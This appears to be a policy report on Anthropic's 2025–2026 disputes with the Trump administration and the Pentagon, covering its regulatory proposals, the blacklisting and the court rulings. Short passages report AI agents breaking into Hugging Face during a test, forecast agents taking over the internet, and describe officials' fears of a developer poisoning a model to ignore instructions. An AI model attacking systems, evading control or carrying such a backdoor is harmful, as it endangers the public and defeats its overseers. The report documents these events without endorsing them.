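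Anthropic's stricter federal proposal of June 2026 also has thresholds. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover a developer only if the developer trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A new company that had raised billions could cross the research threshold before it sold anything. The proposal might therefore protect Anthropic from a few very rich newcomers, but it would hardly damage startups in general.

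The charge is more plausible if the victims are Anthropic's large competitors, because rules for the biggest developers raise those companies' costs. But those companies' models could also do the most harm, so a developer that sincerely feared the technology would ask for much the same law. Anthropic also proposed that a government agency have the power to block or withdraw unsafe models, including Anthropic's own. This counts somewhat against a purely selfish motive, though an established company may cope with a regulator better than a new one would.

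Later, during the export-control dispute of June 2026, Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s feud with AI company Anthropic keeps heating up*. This is compatible with his earlier charge that the company talked about safety only for advantage, since such a company would neglect safety when it hurt the business. But a developer that wanted to satisfy Sacks would have struggled to tell whether to strengthen or relax its safety commitments.

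### The September 2026 essay

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further than he had in June, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test unrelated to the company. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet. Il Foglio objected that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test and that Amodei didn't explain the basis for his forecast.

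Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that the evaluators could publish unfavourable findings, but that Amodei hadn't promised to slow down alone.

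Rival chief executives quickly backed him. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

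This support changes the capture argument, because rivals wouldn't normally welcome a scheme to raise their own costs but might welcome one that protected all the leaders from newcomers. Il Foglio called the plan a sort of cartel. The plan's need for an antitrust exemption supports that reading, as does Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the disadvantage of slowing down alone, which Fudenberg and Koh modelled, is an honest reason to coordinate. The suspicion extended beyond Trump's supporters. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

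### Trump's "hoax" remark and the meetings that followed

Trump's first response was fairly mild. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The Associated Press's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reported that Sacks, by then co-chair of a White House advisory council, told the AI leaders that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. That is a fair challenge to companies that ask the government to restrain them, although such an agreement might break antitrust law without an exemption.

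Trump was much harsher the next day. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and said that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put a phone call with Trump on speakerphone at a conference. Trump called the fears a "hoax" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*), but added that "we have to be a little bit careful" (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). Vice President JD Vance made a version of Sacks's argument, saying that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

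Trump's post came closest to a threat. He wrote that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and would continue to do so. He didn't say what he would do next, but the government had already blacklisted Anthropic and restricted its exports that year, so the company had reason to take the remark seriously.

On 15 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke by video with Tom Brown, the Anthropic executive who had negotiated an end to the export controls. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reported that the conversation was about safety risks, and that the Pentagon said its stance on the company hadn't changed. Earlier that month Brown had publicly praised Trump's support for data centres, and Lutnick had said Anthropic had "gotten religion".

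Anthropic didn't withdraw its commitment. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that the company had started work with embedded evaluators by November, and also proposes five principles for legislation. Trump's attack can't have prompted the promises on evaluators, because Amodei and Altman had already made them. There is also no public sign that the attack weakened those promises.

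### A voluntary accord, and a softer tone

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety promises, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but Trump called it "morally" binding, as The Free Press Journal reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

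The accord's four layers overlap with the first step of Amodei's plan but don't limit the pace of development. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The accord fits Lyon and Maxwell's account of voluntary agreements reasonably well, except that here the president didn't want a binding rule. The signatures don't show why he wanted an accord. The break-ins by AI agents had alarmed people, and The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) described AI as a political liability ahead of the midterm elections.

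In an interview broadcast in early November, after the Democrats won those elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that he didn't make clear what kind he would accept. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported that he was also ready to work with Democrats on safeguards.

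On 19 November Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation", as do the press pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". This matters because opposition to "globalist" regulation would leave room for a strict American law. In both versions he also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, and he announced no new measure.

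Trump accepted guardrails in principle on 13 September and spoke of a hoax the next day. His remarks varied about as much over those two days as over the next two months, so they are weak evidence that he softened between September and November. A developer would have been unwise to base its plans on any one remark.

### What public statements leave out

In these episodes, Anthropic visibly changed mostly its tone and lobbying. It stressed its agreement with the administration, sent executives to Washington and praised policies it could support. There is weaker evidence that criticism changed its hiring. Amodei mentioned the company's Republican hires in response to criticism, but they had joined before he wrote, and he presented hiring from both parties as normal in the industry. The safety commitments that changed in September became stricter, while the president was attacking the people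 who asked for restraint.

Criticism may also have prevented some promises, which the public record wouldn't show. Anthropic might have promised more in October 2025 if Sacks had not criticized the company.

Much of the pressure is private. In November 2025, Huang, Sacks and another adviser warned Trump in the Oval Office about differing state AI laws, and shortly afterwards Trump posted against such laws, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation*. The public learned of the meeting only because people familiar with it talked to reporters. People who saw only the post would not have known that a chip supplier to the AI industry had helped prompt it.

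Officials can also keep the terms of an arrangement private. In August 2026 the White House briefed developers on a framework for testing their models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it had no plans to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies left out of the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to take part. If a developer agreed to delay a release or relax a safeguard under those terms, outsiders might never know.

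The public record probably also overrepresents companies that resist. Officials have little reason to attack a developer that has quietly given them what they wanted. Anthropic's refusals are well documented partly because they led to public arguments, and the record would contain almost nothing about a rival that conceded privately.

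## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and Anthropic's refusal

Companies rarely disclose what they concede to officials in private. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an exception, because the company sued and the government had to file internal records in court. The records include emails from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the talks. The Northern District of California relied on these records for the undisputed facts in its August 2026 order. A fact counts as undisputed if neither side offered evidence against it. This standard is reliable enough for dates and documents, but some accounts of meetings come from only one side.

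### The relationship before the dispute

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, in March 2025 through the platforms of the defence software company Palantir and others. In June the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, nobody at the Pentagon had raised concerns about supply chain risk or questioned whether the company could be trusted before the dispute became public.

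Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its D.C. Circuit case, adds that as far as the company knew, the Pentagon did not object to these terms when it started using the models.

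By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. One defence official admitted that removing it would be very painful. This dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power and the Pentagon a reason to examine the company's terms more closely. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, Michael reviewed Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration, and decided that they limited the military too much. He wanted terms that were "rational relative to our mission set".

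### How the two restrictions worked

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse. Claude Gov's monitoring software could record a risk score for each prompt but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The two disputed restrictions were in the usage policy.

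If a Pentagon analyst had used Claude Gov to build profiles of thousands of Americans, the analyst would have broken the policy, but Anthropic could not have noticed unless somebody told the company. The work would have continued unless Claude's training had made it refuse.

Anthropic also couldn't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon was already running. Deployed models don't change on their own, and the company can't patch them like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The government later argued that Anthropic could still build its own moral judgments into the next model without telling anybody.

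In a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people. He said that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

### What each side wrote

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept the "all lawful uses" clause, which would also cover the department's contractors and subcontractors.

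Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits he wanted to keep. He wrote that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, but he accepted in his public statement of 26 February that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. Better models could therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance because they would be better at assembling scattered data about people.

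In an email on 15 January, Amodei explained the proposed guardrails and presented them as advice from people who knew how the models fail. He wrote that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. But Anthropic also held that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon could accept an engineer's warning about reliability and still object to a supplier using its own values to decide what the military may do.

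Michael had written the day before, after a gap of several weeks. The holidays and Amodei's illness had delayed the talks, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). Michael hoped Anthropic had moved closer to the Pentagon's view, but Amodei repeated his two limits. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles", according to *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026).

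Anthropic was offering exceptions for defensive uses, and one of Michael's objections was that the military doesn't distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. Intercepting a missile is clearly defensive, but a system that shoots down drones might also be able to fire on the people launching them. If the contract allowed only the first use, someone would have to decide which uses counted as defensive.

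Axios reported that the Pentagon objected to both restrictions on the grounds that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" have many grey areas, and that it couldn't argue individual cases with a private company. The military has its own procedures for deciding how to use a tool it has bought. Michael argued that the government should have the final say, according to a person familiar with the talks quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

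Ambiguous cases were a real difficulty, because commanders already have to interpret the law and would also have to interpret the contract's limits, which Anthropic might read differently. But Anthropic couldn't watch or interrupt operations, so a disagreement would normally have come up before or after a mission. The company's main sanction was to stop supplying new models, which would be serious for a department that depended on them but much weaker than control over an operation in progress.

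The Pentagon also said that it didn't want the uses Anthropic feared. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a senior official said that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used", and that the department had only ever given lawful orders. Amodei answered that the law permits a good deal of domestic surveillance. For example, agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have ruled out the surveillance he was trying to prevent.

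### The missile question and the Venezuelan raid

Two incidents convinced Pentagon officials that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. The first came in early December, when Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them.

According to people familiar with the administration who spoke to Albergotti, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract allowed missile defence. Michael later gave a sworn account of a meeting on 4 December, apparently the same exchange. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

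The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could have written missile defence into its drafts and also said that any unforeseen use would need its agreement. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael described this as an "approval role" in the Pentagon's chain of operational decisions. That is an exaggeration, since most operations would never have needed an exception. But Anthropic would still have had to approve any exceptions, and seeking its approval during an attack would be a problem.

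The second incident followed the January operation in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. The military had used Claude during it through Palantir. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and a Palantir executive who took the question as disapproval reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern.

In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that their existing terms clearly permitted, during active operations. He appears to have meant the same episode. The Northern District of California noted that the government's records didn't show whether the question concerned Claude's performance, the law or morality. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to it. The incident is weak evidence that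 Anthropic wanted to interfere. Still, a customer running a secret operation might reasonably dislike a supplier asking about it afterwards.

### From private talks to public threats

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January put the "any lawful use" requirement under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Michael had been making this demand of Anthropic for months, but the memorandum made it department policy, which left him less room to compromise.

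Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February that the demand went to four leading developers and covered weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. An administration official said the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic. Hegseth had already said publicly that he wouldn't use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

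In January Amodei also published a long essay calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. He and Michael complained by email about the "noise" in the press. On the night of 15 February Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

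The private exchanges stayed courteous. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided to drop Anthropic. This makes it harder to say he was trying to force the military to accept his terms, although switching would be slow and expensive because the Pentagon depended on Claude.

### The meeting of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei in Washington on 24 February. The only detailed account in the court record comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government didn't dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. According to Heck, he didn't say the models were unsafe or vulnerable to compromise.

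He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act.

These threats imply opposite things about Claude. If Hegseth feared that Anthropic might sabotage its models, forcing the company to hand over more of them would have increased the danger. If he thought the military needed Claude, banning it would have deprived troops of it.

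Hegseth presented the measures as alternatives, but a senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that Hegseth would use both. In that case, the government would have compelled Anthropic to supply a product while labelling it too risky to use.

The threats make more sense together if the Pentagon was worried about depending on a supplier that set conditions. It could end that dependence by removing either the conditions or the supplier, and Hegseth's remark about veto power suggests that he had this worry. But the Pentagon could have addressed it by canceling the contract and finding another supplier. It didn't need to find a risk of sabotage for that, and it had no reason to threaten the supplier's business with other agencies.

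The combination was easier to understand as a negotiating tactic. The designation would have made refusal expensive, and the Pentagon would still have got Claude through the Defense Production Act.

### Amodei's refusal and the final offers

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the request. He also said Anthropic would keep its models available on the terms it had proposed "for as long as required", as Collins reported for TechRadar.

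As the deadline approached, Michael replied on social media that Amodei was a "liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026). The insults were a sharp change from the emails and made it harder for either man to compromise without embarrassment.

In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, Michael said the Pentagon had also offered concessions and was willing to keep talking until the deadline. Amodei thought the concessions had little substance and told Michael that the latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", according to The Next Web. Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* quotes a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon had qualified its promises with phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let the administration decide what the promises meant.

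By Friday the main obstacle was the Pentagon's demand to use Claude to analyse data about Americans collected in bulk, such as location histories, web searches and card transactions. Anthropic's leaders said this went too far. A source told Axios that Michael was still on the phone offering a deal when Hegseth announced the blacklisting. According to the source, the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of such data, including financial records bought from brokers.

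These details come from unnamed sources, at least some of whom probably sympathised with Anthropic. If they are right, the argument had become much more concrete than the public statements suggested. The Pentagon said mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, but Anthropic used the term for something the law allowed and the Pentagon wanted to be able to do.

### The two directives of 27 February

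Trump posted at 3:47 p.m., a little over an hour before the deadline, and accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

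In the post barring military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, but wrote that the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. He called the decision final.

These orders kept elements of both earlier threats. Hegseth had declared Anthropic a danger to national security while requiring it to keep supplying the military, and Trump had threatened to punish the company if it didn't cooperate. A phase-out can be justified, since removing software from classified systems takes time and troops need something to use meanwhile. But it suggests that neither man expected Anthropic to sabotage Claude in the next few months, when the company had the most reason to be angry.

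Agencies with no part in the military dispute acted at once:

- The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies.
- The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude on 28 February.
- The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.
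- The Department of Homeland Security prepared to block its staff from reaching the company's tools.

None of these agencies had been negotiating over autonomous weapons. For them, the president's post was enough.

### The designations and the "very close" email

On 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced his decision and called it final, Michael completed a formal four-page memorandum explaining the risk. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

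Michael described a risk that began as a manageable technical and business matter. By his account, it grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company asked for what he called an approval role. It grew further when Anthropic used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and then when the company asked questions about an active operation. Two of these complaints concern what Anthropic might do to military users. The complaint about the press, which concerns criticism, became central to the lawsuits.

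Hegseth signed designations under both Section 3252 and FASCSA on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. The FASCSA notice covered all the company's products and imposed every exclusion the law permits, effective immediately, but gave no supporting facts. Anthropic said it first saw the reasons on 19 March, after it had sued. The government also cancelled the $200 million agreement.

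On the morning of 4 March, before the notices arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract. He thanked Amodei for being fast and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He hoped the wording would work, because he was running out of time.

Two days earlier, the same official had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. A contract might have relieved a fear that the company would withhold its product or argue about permitted uses, but hardly a fear of secret sabotage. Anthropic pointed out in its brief that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint.

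The two men's public accounts conflicted. Amodei said that there had been productive conversations over several days about serving the Pentagon within Anthropic's "two narrow exceptions" and about a smooth transition if that proved impossible. Michael then wrote on X that there was no active negotiation (Fortune, 2026). He may have meant that the talks had ended by the time he posted. But the email supports Amodei's statement that they had continued after the blacklisting, which Michael's post did not mention.

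Michael explained his fears more fully on a podcast that week. He worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for instance by training it to invent answers or ignore instructions (Fortune, 2026). He denied favouring any company and said he wanted all of them. The Next Web noted that financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. This is a reason to treat his account with some care, but he also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which an official who only wanted to help xAI would have had little reason to do.

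### What Anthropic conceded and what it kept

The table shows the two sides' positions at the end of February. Press reports are the source for the Pentagon's wish to analyse bulk data, and the rest comes mainly from court records and the parties' own statements.

| Issue | Anthropic | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Most other usage restrictions | Agreed to drop them | Wanted all restrictions removed |
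| Missile defence | Would allow it, including automated defence | Did not want to rely on exceptions |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Refused, because Claude was not reliable enough | Wanted to decide under the law and its own procedures |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refused, including the analysis of bulk data | Called it illegal already, but reportedly wanted to analyse bulk data |
| Move to another supplier | Offered to help and to keep Claude available | Required up to six months of further service |

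Anthropic had apparently narrowed its demands to the two restrictions before Hegseth threatened to blacklist it. At that stage, it mainly risked losing Pentagon business. Anthropic made no visible concession on either restriction after the much larger threat of 24 February. Ordinary bargaining by an important customer therefore seems to have changed more of Anthropic's terms than the ultimatum did.

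That comparison is weaker evidence against the ultimatum's effectiveness than it seems, because the easiest concessions usually come first. By late February, only the terms Anthropic cared about most were left, and it had defended them in public. Under the decision rule described earlier, the company's refusal suggests three possible explanations, all compatible with the emails: it valued these two terms very highly, doubted that the penalty would last, or wasn't deciding on commercial grounds.

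It is also unclear which side changed its position in the days before the "very close" email. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* cites a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking who said there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted any lawful use. Yet people at the company or advising Amodei believed they had nearly reached a deal. Both could be true if the negotiators had found wording that each side could interpret in its own way. Such a contract might have lasted only until the Pentagon wanted to do something that only one interpretation allowed.

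### The removal of Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. Contractors had to stop using the products in their Pentagon work, and officials had to write the ban into current and future contracts.

Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude heavily in the war with Iran, where AI helped it identify possible targets quickly. Judge Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended the Section 3252 designation and the two directives, but it didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or bar it from changing suppliers. The Pentagon could therefore still remove Claude while the lawsuits continued.

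In April Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. News reports cited by the federal court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The rest of the department, meanwhile, had orders to remove Anthropic's products.

In September 2026 the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It had also removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse battlefield data and find targets.

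## What two courts found about the government's motive and powers

Two federal courts ruled on the blacklisting in 2026 and reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held 2–1 that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and had the power to do so. The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, but they also drew opposite conclusions about motive from many of the same documents.

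### When official pressure breaks the law

American officials may criticise a company as harshly as they like, and government departments may choose their own suppliers. But the First Amendment forbids both from using official power to suppress or punish speech. Most of the law on jawboning, or informal government pressure on private parties, comes from three Supreme Court cases.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it told distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers later visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the list. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people don't lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threats.

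*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on a speaker's business partners. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to treat an insurer's unrelated violations leniently if the insurer cut ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Judges must ask whether the official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They can consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

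By those standards, Sacks's "fear-mongering" post of October 2025 was ordinary criticism, since he threatened nothing. Hegseth's ultimatum was a threat, but a buyer is allowed to threaten to leave if it doesn't get the terms it wants. The ultimatum was therefore unconstitutional only if Hegseth was trying to punish or suppress Anthropic's speech.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to challenge successful government pressure in court. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's efforts to get platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against them without deciding whether officials had gone too far. The plaintiffs couldn't trace the removal of their posts to particular officials, because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. Anyone who sued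 because officials had privately persuaded an AI developer to weaken a safeguard would probably face the same problem.

Anthropic had a more direct claim, because officials had acted against the company itself. To prove retaliation in California's federal courts, a company must show that:

- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak;
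- the speech was a substantial motive for the action.

The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer. In 1996, the Supreme Court ruled in the case of a Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised the county commissioners. It held that government contractors have some protection against losing work for what they say, but that judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its services well.

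### The four-page memorandum

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. She reviewed Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post barring military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, and the Section 3252 designation. She wrote that the government's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March. Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions three days earlier. The only older document the government offered in support was an outside vendor's background report, dated two days after the ultimatum. She found no evidence in it of the risks officials later cited.

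The main risk described in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael repeated this in a declaration on 17 March, calling interference "reasonably likely". A week later he filed another declaration that discussed only model updates. By the summer the government had stopped disputing that Anthropic lacked access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to "poison" a future version.

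Michael had also warned in the memorandum about hard-to-detect changes in new models, so the government's lawyers didn't invent that argument for the lawsuit. Judge Lin treated it as a secondary concern. She noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, and that the government didn't claim its audit of Anthropic's existing software had found any tampering.

### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

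The government argued that the dispute was only a contract negotiation and involved no speech. Judge Lin disagreed, relying partly on *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court recognized that pressure on business relationships can involve expression. Anthropic had publicly stated which limits on frontier AI it thought the government should accept, and that was a matter of public concern even though a contract depended on it.

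On motive, she relied mainly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling", and both he and Trump had accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. In the memorandum, Michael had listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons it had become a greater risk. She also saw little reason to announce the punishment on social media before anyone had made the formal findings, except to make an example of the company.

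The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same risk in a company that refused silently. Judge Lin rejected this, partly because the government had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the designation. That inference is questionable, because Hegseth had told Anthropic it could avoid the designation by accepting "all lawful uses" by that afternoon.

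Her other, stronger reason was that the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years, and the Northern District of California record contained no supply chain concern from before the public dispute. The government also produced no record of officials deciding before then that the restrictions were unacceptable because the Pentagon had come to depend on the tool. A customer might reasonably reach that view after tolerating the same restriction when the tool was minor.

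The government also pointed out that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, which would be odd if the statements were the problem. Judge Lin thought Michael was trying to get a contract while Hegseth and Trump were punishing the company in public. She accepted that they might have made a quiet deal afterward.

She held that the test for contractors, which is more forgiving to the government, didn't apply, because barring a company from all federal work and from private business with military contractors goes far beyond ending a contract. In her view, the government would have lost under that test too, because the measures reached agencies with no role in national security. When she asked at the hearing whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer declined to say yes or no.

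### Due process and Section 3252

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. A company whose reputation was damaged must show that it also lost something it was legally entitled to, such as the right to compete for government contracts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both harms. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing. An earlier hearing could have corrected the mistake about remote access.

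Urgency can excuse a lack of notice, for example when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Judge Lin found no comparable urgency here. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days before hers, which held that the government should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before adding the company to its list of "Chinese military companies".

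Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The law defined the danger as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Judge Lin concluded that the law covers hidden attacks and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She wrote that the government's reading would let officials designate any supplier they found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

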